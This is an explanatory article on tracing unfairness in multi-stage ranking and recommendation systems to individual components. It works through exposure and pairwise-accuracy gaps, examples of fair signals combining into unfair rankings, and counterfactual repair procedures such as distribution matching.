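# Finding which component makes a multi-stage ranking system unfair

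## What is a multi-stage ranking system, and how is its unfairness measured?

A multi-stage ranking system ranks a very large collection of items (job advertisements, books, videos, job applicants) for a particular user in several steps, each using a different model or rule. Most large search engines, recommendation feeds and hiring tools work this way. Users look mainly at the top of a list, so the order affects which employers get applicants and which writers get readers. When the order favours one group over another, the operator has to find out which component (any separately built part of the system) is responsible. End-to-end fairness is the fairness of the final list that the user sees.

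### From millions of vacancies to one list

When a job seeker opens a job site with several million vacancies, the site has a fraction of a second to pick perhaps ten to show. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes how this kind of system works. A retriever first cuts the millions of vacancies to hundreds or thousands with a fast approximate search. Separate models then predict whether the job seeker will view, click on or apply for each remaining vacancy. A final step computes a weighted sum of these predictions for each vacancy and sorts the vacancies by the result. The paper lists Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify as companies that say or suggest they use some variant of this design.

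Ranking is split into stages for speed. In Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), one retrieval method uses a neural network to turn the user into a list of numbers and a second network to do the same for each item. An item becomes a candidate if its list closely matches the user's. Because the item network takes no information about the user as input, Meta can compute its output ahead of time, but the retriever cannot use features that describe user and item together, which are usually the most informative. A light ranking model then sorts thousands of candidates, and a heavier one scores only the best 100. The heavier model predicts how likely the user is to click on a post, to like it, or to ask to see less of that kind. Meta multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers tune, adds the results for clicks and likes, and subtracts the result for "see less",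 so posts likely to annoy the user rank lower. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, say, a post with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02 scores 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4.

A reranker makes the final decisions about which posts appear and in what order. It can remove harmful posts or stop two posts by the same author from appearing in a row. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among the aims of this step, so a company may use the reranker to try to correct a disparity, or a commercial rule applied there may introduce one.

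A signal is a score that one model gives an item and that the system combines with other scores, for example through a weighted sum or a product. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a book recommender that multiplies the predicted probability of a click by the star rating predicted for readers who do click, which gives the expected rating. Ranking by clicks alone would reward clickbait, and ranking by ratings alone would favour books that nobody opens. For job sites, the model of job search in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) implies that ranking vacancies only by how much the seeker would like them, or only by the chance of being hired, is generally worse for the seeker than ranking by a suitable combination of the two.

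The rule for combining scores can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. Suppose vacancy X has a click score of 0.5 and an application score of 0.02, while vacancy Y has 0.2 and 0.1. A plain sum puts X first (0.52 against 0.30). A product puts Y first (0.02 against 0.01), because one very low score is enough to make the product low. A sum that gives applications five times the weight of clicks also puts Y first (0.7 against 0.6). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order of positive scores. Results about products therefore also apply to sums, provided one keeps track of whether the scores are on the original or the logarithmic scale.

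### Who owns the parts

Different teams often build the signals. Wang and colleagues describe one team that predicts clicks, a second that predicts ratings or survey answers and a third that predicts item quality. Hsu and colleagues add that a separate engineering group may run the retriever, and that this group tends to judge its work by speed, memory use and how many clicked items the retriever finds. Each team can check its own model, but the final list depends on all the models and on weights and reranking rules that belong to none of the modelling teams.

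Even finding out what a model does can take work. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), and its product teams used to keep separate records of them, if they kept any. When something broke, the on-call engineer had to ask a model's owner what it did and how important it was. Meta has since built a central registry for reliability. Someone tracing a disparity would need the same basic information, and would also need to know how the models' outputs interact.

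One team's model can also inherit problems from another team's. For Explore, Meta trains the light ranking model to predict which items the heavy model will place near the top. If the heavy model undervalues some group of posts, the light model will probably learn to discard them before they reach the heavy model. An audit of the light model alone would then find a disparity that originated in another team's model.

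### Signals side by side, stages in a row

Signals work in parallel. Every model scores the same candidates, and the system then combines the scores. An analyst with a log of all those scores can see how a different click model would change the ranking by replacing the click scores, recomputing the totals and sorting again, since the other models' scores stay valid.

Stages run in sequence, and each passes only some items, or a new order, to the next. If the retriever changes, different vacancies reach the later stages. The log has no application scores for vacancies the old retriever removed, so the analyst has to rerun the later models on the new set of vacancies. Unfairness in one stage can also be hidden in later stages, because the items it removed never reach them. A system usually has both sequential stages and several parallel signals inside one of them, so a diagnosis has to begin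 by establishing whether the suspected component is a stage or a signal.

Some recent designs make the stages less separate. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a ByteDance paper, describes the conventional arrangement, in which engineers design, train and serve the stages independently. It replaces this with a single neural network that performs retrieval, preliminary ranking and final ranking as three tasks. The stages still narrow the candidates down, but they share most of what the network has learned about the user. Another design, OneRec, generates recommendations directly, without a sequence of stages. When stages share a network, an engineer can still ask what one stage contributed to a disparity, but retraining that stage is likely to change the others too.

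### Fairness to whom?

A group is a set of items or people with some attribute in common, such as books by women or vacancies from small employers. Item-side fairness concerns the things ranked and the people or organizations that provide them, while user-side fairness concerns the people who receive the rankings. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017), by Robin Burke, drew this distinction between providers and consumers and pointed out that some systems need to be fair to both. The same person can be a user when a job site recommends vacancies and an item when it recommends applicants to an employer.

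Hsu and colleagues measure unfairness to users by comparing how useful the recommendations are to each group. In their hypothetical example, one group of job seekers prefers attractive-sounding jobs and another prefers jobs that fit their background. If a site combines its click and application predictions using the same weights for everyone, its rankings will tend to suit the majority, even if every prediction is accurate. The unfairness then comes from the weights, so inspecting the prediction models would not reveal it.

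The two measures below are item-side and require knowing which items belong to which group. This is often difficult in practice. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that protected attributes of item providers are rarely available.

### The exposure gap

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat users' attention as a scarce resource that a ranking hands out. Their example has six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top. With a standard formula for how attention falls off down a list, the women together receive about 45 percent less of it than the men, for an average difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper puts the loss at 30 percent, which is close to the difference as a share of all exposure, 29 percent.)

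Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a single number. An item's exposure is its rank raised to the power −w, where rank 1 is the top and w sets how quickly attention falls. A group's exposure is the sum over its items, and the exposure gap between groups A and B is

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{exp}} = \frac{|\text{Exposure}(A) - \text{Exposure}(B)|}{\text{Exposure}(A) + \text{Exposure}(B)}, \qquad \text{Exposure}(A) = \sum_{x \in A} \text{rank}(x)^{-w}$$

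If w is 0, all positions count the same. With w = 0.65, the value used in their experiments, the first four positions count for 1, 0.637, 0.490 and 0.406, which add up to 2.533. Three orders of two A items and two B items give the following results.

| Order | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 1.637 | 0.896 | 0.29 |
| A, B, A, B | 1.490 | 1.043 | 0.18 |
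| A, B, B, A | 1.406 | 1.127 | 0.11 |

No ordering of these four items brings the gap below 0.11, because first place gets so much exposure. Longer lists can come much closer to zero. The absolute value also doesn't show which group has more exposure, so it helps to report both groups' exposures alongside the gap.

Since the formula uses totals, a larger group gets more exposure even from a random shuffle. Wang and colleagues analyse a credit dataset with 690 men and 310 women, where a shuffle gives a gap of about 0.38, so they treat zero as the target only for groups of equal size. Singh and Joachims avoid the problem by comparing average exposure per item.

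The measure is based on demographic parity, the idea that groups should receive equal attention regardless of what users want. Ignoring what users want is also its weakness, because parity would require the same ranking even if the three women in the example had relevance 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Singh and Joachims therefore also offer a version in which exposure is proportional to a group's average relevance, and they argue that no single definition suits every application.

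### The pairwise accuracy gap

A second measure starts from what users wanted. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, take pairs of items in which the user clicked one and ignored the other, and ask how often the system had ranked the clicked item higher. For fairness between groups, the telling pairs contain one item from each group. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, f is the final score and y is 1 for a clicked item and 0 for an ignored one:

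$$\text{PairAcc}(A > B) = P\big(f(x_i) > f(x_j) \mid y_i > y_j,\ x_i \in A,\ x_j \in B\big)$$

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{pair}} = |\text{PairAcc}(A > B) - \text{PairAcc}(B > A)|$$

An example from Beutel and colleagues shows why the comparison is restricted to mixed pairs. In one ranking, the order is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In another, the order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Overall accuracy is the same because the clicked item is fourth both times, above two of the other five items. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranks above none, because the second ranking puts all of group B below group A even though the user wants a B item.

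This measure follows the principle of equal opportunity, that wanted items should have the same chance of ranking well whichever group they come from. It can disagree with the exposure gap. Suppose users want two of three A items and one of three B items, and the system ranks all the wanted ones first, in the order A, A, B, A, B, B. Every mixed pair is correct, so the pairwise gap is zero, but the exposure gap at w = 0.65 is 0.28. Whether that list is unfair depends on which principle one accepts, and a component may look responsible under one measure and harmless under the other.

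Clicks are an imperfect measure of preference because people click what they see first. For a small share of requests, Beutel and colleagues therefore choose two candidates at random and show them in positions two and three, in random order, so that a click reflects preference more than placement. To avoid rewarding clickbait, their full definition also compares only clicked items that users went on to engage with equally. The simpler formula above omits that condition.

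Both measures work on any order, including the one a single signal would produce alone, which gives that component's own gap. In a production recommender that Wang and colleagues examined, the click signal's own pairwise gap was 0.10, and those of two satisfaction signals were 0.18 and 0.11. The final ranking was right for 59 percent of the pairs in which the user wanted the group A item and 74 percent of those in which the user wanted the group B item, a gap of 0.15. That gap can't be calculated from the three signals' own gaps because it depends on how the scores line up item by item. Signals with no gap of their own can still combine into an unfair ranking.

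### The diagnostic question

Own gaps describe components in isolation, whereas the operator wants to know what changing a component would do to the final list. Write D for the end-to-end disparity on a chosen measure, f₁ to f_K for the components as they are, and g for an altered version of component k. The effect of the alteration is

$$D(f_1, \dots, f_k, \dots, f_K) - D(f_1, \dots, g, \dots, f_K)$$

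and a positive value means that the disparity shrinks. The answer depends on g, as four invented vacancies show. Group A are large employers, group B small ones, and the site adds two signals.

| Vacancy | Click | Satisfaction | Sum | Sum with equalised clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| A2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| B1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The site's order is A2, A1, B1, B2, with an exposure gap of 0.29. If the engineers remove the click signal, ranking by satisfaction alone gives A2, B1, B2, A1 and a gap of 0.11. If they instead equalise the signal by giving the small employers' vacancies the large employers' click scores of 8 and 6, the order is A2, B1, A1, B2 and the gap is 0.18. So the click signal accounts for 62 percent of the disparity compared with having no click signal, and 40 percent compared with having one that scores both groups alike.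 Both figures assume that the satisfaction model stays the same.

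## Why can components that look fair add up to an unfair system?

If a company requires each modelling team to make its own model fair, the combined ranking can still be unfair, because checking one component at a time doesn't show which scores occur together on the same item. Conversely, components with large gaps of their own sometimes produce a fair list, and repairing one of them can make the list less fair.

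### Four books

Wang and colleagues show this with their book recommender, which multiplies click and rating scores. Their example has two books by non-white authors (N1 and N2) and two by white authors (W1 and W2).

| Book | Click | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| N2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| W1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| W2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking by clicks gives N2, W2, W1, N1, and ranking by ratings gives N1, W1, W2, N2. In both lists, the non-white authors are first and last, and the white authors are in between. Ranking by the product of clicks and ratings puts both white authors on top.

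Whether the two signals count as fair depends on how attention falls off down the list. In their general version of the example, Wang and colleagues assume only two levels of exposure, one for each half of the list. Each group then has one book in each half, so both signals have an own gap of exactly zero. With the exposure formula used earlier (w = 0.65), first place gets so much exposure that each signal has an own gap of 0.11 in favour of the non-white authors. Yet ranking by the product of the two signals produces a larger gap, 0.29, in favour of the white authors.

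The reason lies in how the scores pair up. Both groups average 0.25 on clicks and 0.25 on ratings, but for any group

$$\text{average}(\text{click} \times \text{rating}) = \text{average}(\text{click}) \times \text{average}(\text{rating}) + \text{covariance}$$

where the covariance is negative if books with high click scores tend to have low ratings. It is −0.0225 for the non-white authors and −0.0025 for the white authors, which gives average products of 0.04 and 0.06. Each non-white author's book is strong on one signal and weak on the other, and multiplication penalises that imbalance. If the recommender added the scores, all four books would tie at 0.5. Addition isn't safe in general, though, since adding the logarithms of these scores would reproduce the unfair order.

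The exposure gap can be just as large when the scores differ only slightly. If 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 1.001, 1.002, 1.003 and 1.004, the products are 1.005004 for the non-white authors and 1.005006 for the white authors, so the order stays the same.

### The same problem with wanted items

This can still happen when fairness is measured against what users want. Wang and colleagues give a second example, with eight items, in which both signals have a pairwise accuracy gap of zero.

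| Items | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, group A | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Unwanted, group B | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 6, 6 |
| Wanted, group B | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 16 |
| Unwanted, group A | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 6, 6 |

On either signal alone, a wanted item that scores 4 ranks above both unwanted items from the other group, and a wanted item that scores 1 ranks below both, so pairwise accuracy is 0.5 for each group. When the signals are multiplied, the wanted A items score 4 and rank below the unwanted B items, which score 6. One wanted B item scores 16 and ranks above both unwanted A items. Accuracy falls to 0 for group A but stays at 0.5 for group B, a gap of 0.5.

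This example is harsher than the one with the books because no fairness measure computed from one signal at a time, however strict, could find a difference between the groups. On each signal, wanted items score 1 and 4 in both groups, and unwanted items score 2 and 3. The groups differ only in that the high scores coincide for wanted B items but never for wanted A items.

For fairness to users, Hsu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference in usefulness between two groups. Perfect models would remove only part of this bound, because the rest comes from the shared weights.

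### Yes-or-no decisions

Researchers knew of the problem in classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions, before Wang and colleagues studied rankings. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) deals mainly with individual fairness, which requires that two people's chances of a "yes" differ by no more than their relevant qualifications do, so equally qualified people must have equal chances.

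In one of Dwork and Ilvento's cases, two advertisers compete for a single space on a page. Suppose an employer bids for two equally qualified people with probability 0.8 each. A grocery service bids with probability 0.5 for the one who often shops online and 0.1 for the other, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The frequent shopper sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the other person with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The employer treated them identically, and the grocery service had a legitimate reason to distinguish them. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for settling such contests keeps the outcome fair for every pair of fair advertisers. As a remedy, they propose drawing one advertiser at random and letting only that one decide whether to bid, although this results in fewer advertisements being shown.

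They also consider several decisions about the same goal, such as college admissions. Suppose everyone in group B has medium qualifications, while half of group A has high qualifications and half has low. A college admits students with high, medium and low qualifications with probability 1, 0.75 and 0.5 respectively, so both groups have an average chance of 0.75. If everyone applies to two such colleges, the chance of at least one offer is 0.9375 in group B and 0.875 in group A. If students instead needed a "yes" from both decisions, as with admission and financial aid, group B would be behind, with a chance of 0.5625 compared with 0.625 in group A.

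Dwork and Ilvento are wary of calling the two-college result unfair. Applying twice brings all these students' chances closer together, and a college could restore equality between the groups only by ignoring the difference between high and low qualifications. The example is better evidence that combining components can make equal group averages unequal than that anyone was wronged.

How much unfairness can build up across components also depends on the definition of fairness. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, notes that a limit on the difference between two probabilities is easy to meet when both are small. If each of 100 universities admits one applicant with probability 0.01 and a similar applicant with probability 0, each university looks nearly fair, yet the first applicant has a 63 percent chance of at least one offer and the second has no chance.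 Mossé proves that limits on the ratio of the probabilities behave better. The overall ratio stays within the loosest individual limit when one acceptance is enough, but the limits multiply when every decision must be favourable. In that case, two decisions that each allow a 10 percent advantage can together allow 21 percent.

### When later steps compare the survivors

In the college example, each decision does not depend on the others. Ranking stages are often more interdependent, because a later stage may compare an item with the others that got through. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies this with a company that hires a team and later rewards its members. In its example, the hiring step must give similar people similar chances, and the reward step must treat similar members of the same team similarly.

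Meeting those two requirements guarantees almost nothing about the fairness of the whole system. Suppose the company divides all candidates into fixed teams and hires one team at random. If it hires its favoured team, it gives every member a score of 1. If it hires any other team, it gives every member a score of 0. Both steps pass their own tests, because everyone has the same chance of being hired and teammates always get the same score. Yet even with only two steps, two equally qualified people can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

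Redesigning the hiring step doesn't always help. Suppose a company hires two of three equally qualified candidates, a, b and c. It later gives both hires the same score, which is 0 if they are a and b, 1 if they are a and c, and 0.5 if they are b and c. To hire fairly, the company has to choose each pair equally often. If anyone not hired counts as scoring 0, the average scores are then 1/3 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/2 for c.

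In a more realistic case, two employees, Alice and Frank, both have a qualification of 0.8, but Alice's team averages 0.6 and Frank's averages 0.4. If each team divides a bonus pool of 100 according to performance, Alice gets 35, because an equally strong colleague gets the same share, and Frank gets 57. If everyone on a team gets an equal bonus based on the team's average, Alice gets 60 and Frank gets 40. A company that groups its strongest minority employees together for mutual support puts them in Alice's position, so they lose money under the shared pool. If the company instead spreads them out so that each stands out, they are in Frank's position and lose money under equal bonuses. Judging whether the way of forming teams is fair therefore requires knowing the bonus rule.

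Simple audits can miss unfairness that arises when components are combined. An auditor might check that minority and majority employees work in teams of similar average quality. Dwork and colleagues show that a malicious company could pass this check while pairing each minority employee with a slightly stronger majority colleague. If the company promotes the best person in each team, it will hardly ever promote a minority employee.

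The difficulty disappears if the later step scores each item without regard to the others, as many ranking models do. But it returns if the system then applies a cut-off such as "keep the best 100", because whether an item is kept depends on its competitors. A reranker that limits similar items on a page has the same effect.

### Opposite biases can cancel

Unfair components can also combine into a fair system. Wang and colleagues mention that two components may have equal and opposite biases, so improving only one of them makes the final result worse. An example with four invented items and a system that adds two signals shows how this happens.

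| Item | Click | Satisfaction | Sum | Sum with repaired clicks | Sum with repaired satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 7 |
| B2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 3 |

The click signal alone puts both A items first, and the satisfaction signal alone puts both B items first. Each signal on its own has a gap of 0.29, the largest possible for four items in two equal groups. Adding the signals gives the order A1, B1, B2, A2, with a gap of 0.11, the smallest possible. An audit of the separate models would therefore find the largest possible gap in both, even though the combined system has the smallest.

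If the click team alone repairs its model so that the B items get the same click scores as the A items, 8 and 7, the order becomes B1, B2, A1, A2 and the gap rises to 0.29 in favour of group B. If the satisfaction team alone gives the B items the A items' satisfaction scores, 4 and 1, the order becomes A1, A2, B1, B2 and the gap is 0.29 in favour of group A. Either repair has an effect of 0.11 − 0.29 = −0.18 on the disparity. If both teams make their repairs, each A item ties with a B item, and breaking the ties at random favours neither group on average. A company that repairs its models one at a time would have to make the system less fair before making it fairer. Whether it should make the repairs, given that the original list was already even, depends on what fairness requires.

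### When fairness does carry over

Wang and colleagues also prove two theorems about when fair signals produce a fair product. Theorem 1 concerns exposure and assumes only two levels of it, one for each half of the list. If both groups have the same median score, half of each group lies above that median, so each group appears in the top half in proportion to its size. Under this assumption, a signal is therefore fair when the two groups' medians are equal.

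Let X₁ and X₂ be the logarithms of the two signals. The theorem requires that, within each group, X₁, X₂ and their sum all have symmetric distributions, meaning that scores fall off in the same way above and below the centre. If the groups also have equal medians on X₁ and equal medians on X₂, they have equal medians on the sum. The proof uses the fact that a symmetric distribution has its median at its mean, and that means add up:

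$$\text{median}(X_1 + X_2) = \text{mean}(X_1) + \text{mean}(X_2) = \text{median}(X_1) + \text{median}(X_2)$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the left-hand side is too. Without symmetry, the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. Suppose three A items have log scores of 0, 0 and 3 on one signal and 0, 3 and 0 on the other, while three B items score 0 on both. Both groups have a median of 0 on each signal, but the A items' totals are 0, 3 and 3, so their median total is 3, while the B items' median total is 0.

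The theorem also requires equal medians on the logarithmic scale, which the four books don't have. On the original scale both groups have a median of 0.25 on each signal, but the midpoints of their log scores correspond to 0.20 for the non-white authors and 0.24 for the white authors. An analyst therefore has to take logarithms before applying the theorem. Wang and colleagues suggest testing for symmetry by reflecting the scores around their centre and using a statistical test to check whether the reflected and original scores have the same distribution.

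The bigger limitation is that equal medians guarantee equal shares only of the top half of the list. A job seeker who sees ten vacancies out of several thousand never gets near the middle. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses selection when two groups have the same average estimated quality but one group's estimates are more spread out. If the selector takes the highest estimates, the groups have equal selection rates only when exactly half of all candidates are selected. When fewer are selected, the group with less spread is under-represented. For example, if two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same centre, and one group's standard deviation is 1.5 times the other's, the more spread-out group takes about 72 percent of the places in the top tenth.

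The same thing probably explains a result in Wang and colleagues' simulated data, where a gap of 0.25 remained after they had matched both signals across the groups. In one group, items that scored high on one signal tended to score low on the other. This negative correlation reduces the spread of the summed scores, which leaves that group with fewer items near the top. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a loss of symmetry, but the sums of these bell-shaped scores are still nearly symmetric.

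Theorem 2 concerns pairwise accuracy. Take a wanted item i from group A and an unwanted item j from group B, with positive scores on both signals. The difference between their products splits into two terms:

$$f_1(i)f_2(i) - f_1(j)f_2(j) = f_1(i)\,[f_2(i) - f_2(j)] + f_2(j)\,[f_1(i) - f_1(j)]$$

The first term is positive when signal 2 ranks the pair correctly, and the second is positive when signal 1 does. Under the theorem, the product of fair signals is fair if the probability of a positive total equals the sum of the probabilities that each term is positive, and if the same holds for pairs with the groups reversed.

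As printed, this condition is nearly useless. It requires the accuracy of the product to equal the sum of the two signals' accuracies. If both signals beat a coin toss, each accuracy is above 0.5, and the sum exceeds 1. Wang and colleagues say the condition can hold when the two terms always have the same sign, but the three probabilities are then equal, so the first is not the sum of the other two unless all are zero.

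Agreement in sign still helps, because if both signals always order a mixed pair the same way, the product does too. Its accuracy then equals that of either signal, so fair signals give a fair product. In the eight-item example, the product is unfair because the signals disagree on every pair with a wanted A item and agree on every pair with a wanted B item. In practice signals never agree completely, or the company wouldn't need more than one. Fairness therefore depends on how often they conflict in each group and how often the wanted item wins when they do.

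Atwood, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification*, prove a similar result for a system that hides a comment if any of several classifiers flags it. If no two classifiers flag the same comment, the share of harmless comments the system hides is the sum of the shares each classifier flags. So if each classifier flags harmless comments at the same rate for every group, the system also hides them at the same rate for every group. They concede that this no-overlap assumption is very restrictive, since one comment can be both toxic and insulting.

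### What an own gap is good for

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot safely establish whether the system is fair or unfair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends analysing bias in the whole system, not in pieces. That is sound advice for deciding whether a system is fair, but it doesn't help much in finding the component to repair. Dwork and colleagues object that judging a pipeline only as a whole gives its designers no explicit guidance on individual components.

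A signal's own gap is a good guide to the final ranking when that signal's weight is so large that the others do little more than break ties. Otherwise, it only suggests where to investigate. The counterexamples use invented scores, so they show what can happen but not how often. In experiments on real data, Wang et al. and Atwood et al. both found that making the separate models fairer generally made the combined result fairer too.

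Each signal's own gap is much more informative alongside a few other figures. The direction of the gaps shows whether two biases might be cancelling. The spread of each group's scores matters for the top of the list, and the correlation between signals within each group shows whether high scores coincide more often in one group. If every combination of scores is equally common in both groups, ranking by any weighted sum or product will give them equal exposure on average, in every position. This requirement is much stronger than a zero gap on each signal.

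A component's own gap also depends on which requests the analyst pools. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, proves that two unbiased sequences of decisions can combine into one with nearly the maximum bias. Suppose a retriever handles two countries. In the first, it passes all 99 vacancies from large employers and the only vacancy from a small employer. In the second, it rejects the only vacancy from a large employer and all 99 from small employers. Both groups have the same pass rate within each country, but across the two countries the rate is 99 percent for large employers and 1 percent for small ones. An analyst who checks a component country by country should also compute the gap for all countries together.

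## How can a simulated repair show what a component contributes?

In a simulated repair, the analyst replaces one component's output with a better version, leaves the rest of the system unchanged, and measures the final result again. This shows what a repair might achieve before anyone builds it. Researchers used the idea to find sources of error before applying it to fairness.

### People standing in for better models

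*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) looks for the weak part of a system that captions photographs. The system has three components that run in sequence. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns these words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the image. In one case, the final caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had listed "blender" with only a low score, but the language model built an implausible sentence around the word and the reranker chose that sentence, so all three components contributed to the error.

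No program could produce the output of a much better detector, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to correct the output of the real one. Workers added and removed words, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers passed each corrected output to the next component, ran the rest of the system and had workers rate the final captions. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

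| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions (of 1,000) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. But a better reranker can help only if at least one of the ten captions is good, and workers found no good caption for 19 percent of the images.

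Some correct repairs made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it rated a bear with glasses as unlikely. Correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent.

Nushi and colleagues call components entangled if the effect of repairing one depends on the state of another, and they recommend testing combinations of repairs to detect this. For two components, this takes four runs. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, measure the interaction as

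$$I = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{first}} - R_{\text{second}} + R_{\text{neither}}$$

where R is the quality of the result when both, one or neither of the components has been replaced. A positive value means that each repair helps more when the other is also in place. Ye and Hu studied language models that repair databases by choosing which records to change and how to change them. In 17 of 108 cases, correcting only the "how" made the result worse. The model had selected some records that needed no repair, and its overly mild change had limited the damage to them.

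In the captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. The components were therefore nearly independent on average, though strongly entangled for some images.

### The procedure for fairness

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to fairness and call it counterfactual testing. A formula can make a list of scores fair between groups, so they don't need crowdworkers. The procedure below is for a system that multiplies its signals.

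1. For a sample of items, record each item's group and its score on every signal.
2. Multiply the scores, sort the items and compute the end-to-end disparity.
3. Replace the scores of one signal with repaired scores, keeping all the others.
4. Multiply and sort again, and compute the new disparity. The reduction is the effect of repairing that signal.
5. Do the same for the other signals, and for combinations of signals.

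If f is the final score, f_k the recorded score on the signal under repair and g_k the repaired score, the new final score is

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x)\,\frac{g_k(x)}{f_k(x)}$$

The analyst can therefore test a signal without the other signals' scores, provided that none of the tested signal's recorded scores is zero. Three signals give 8 combinations of repaired and unrepaired signals, and ten give 1,024. Testing each combination takes only some multiplication and a sort, whereas the full set of repairs to the captioning system cost up to $1,850 in payments to workers.

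### Distribution matching

For the exposure gap, Wang and colleagues use a repair called distribution matching. The analyst sorts the items in each group by their scores on the signal, then gives the highest-scoring item in group B the score of the highest-scoring item in group A, and so on down the list. The order within each group stays the same. If the groups differ in size, the analyst interpolates, so that an item 30 percent of the way down group B gets the score found 30 percent of the way down group A.

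Wang and colleagues prove that, for groups of equal size, the repaired signal has an own gap of zero if tied items share a rank. A real list has to put one tied item first, but breaking ties at random leaves the gap close to zero.

The following invented example has three vacancies from large employers (A) and three from small ones (B). The arrows show the scores that group B receives from group A.

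| Vacancy | Click | Satisfaction | Product | Clicks repaired | Satisfaction repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A2 | 9 | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| A3 | 7 | 6 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| B1 | 5 → 10 | 3 → 8 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| B2 | 4 → 9 | 2 → 6 | 8 | 18 | 24 | 54 |
| B3 | 3 → 7 | 4 → 9 | 12 | 28 | 27 | 63 |
| Exposure gap | | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

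Repairing both signals removes most of the gap, but repairing either one alone has no effect, because group A's lead on the other signal is enough to keep all its vacancies on top. An analyst who tested only single repairs would wrongly conclude that neither signal matters.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) treats a single repair with no detectable effect as inconclusive whenever another component could be hiding the effect. In the paper's simulated investment system, one component estimates the state of the market and the next uses this estimate to generate scenarios. Replacing the estimate with the true state made no detectable difference to returns. But the scenario generator preserved only 29 percent of the true difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so even a perfect estimate could hardly have helped.

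The repaired vacancies still have a gap of 0.13, while the best possible order of six items has a gap of 0.04. In group A, the vacancy with the most clicks also has the highest satisfaction. In group B, the vacancy with the most clicks is second for satisfaction, and the one with the highest satisfaction has the fewest clicks. Distribution matching changes the scores but keeps this pattern.

### Matching differences and normalising

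Distribution matching doesn't account for what users want, so it doesn't guarantee a pairwise accuracy gap of zero. For that measure, Wang and colleagues match the differences between scores. For each mixed pair in which the user wanted only one item, they subtract the unwanted item's score from the wanted item's. A positive difference means the signal ranked the pair correctly.

Suppose the wanted A items score 3 and 5 on a signal, and the unwanted B items score 4 and 6. The four differences are −3, −1, −1 and 1, so the signal is right for 25 percent of these pairs. If the wanted B items score 6 and 8 and the unwanted A items score 2 and 7, the differences are −1, 1, 4 and 6, and the signal is right for 75 percent. The repair replaces the first set of differences with the second, matching them in order from smallest to largest. Both groups then have an accuracy of 75 percent, and the signal's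 own pairwise gap is zero.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the repaired values belong to pairs, not items. In larger samples, there may be no set of item scores that would produce all the matched differences, in which case the result describes a signal that no model could provide.

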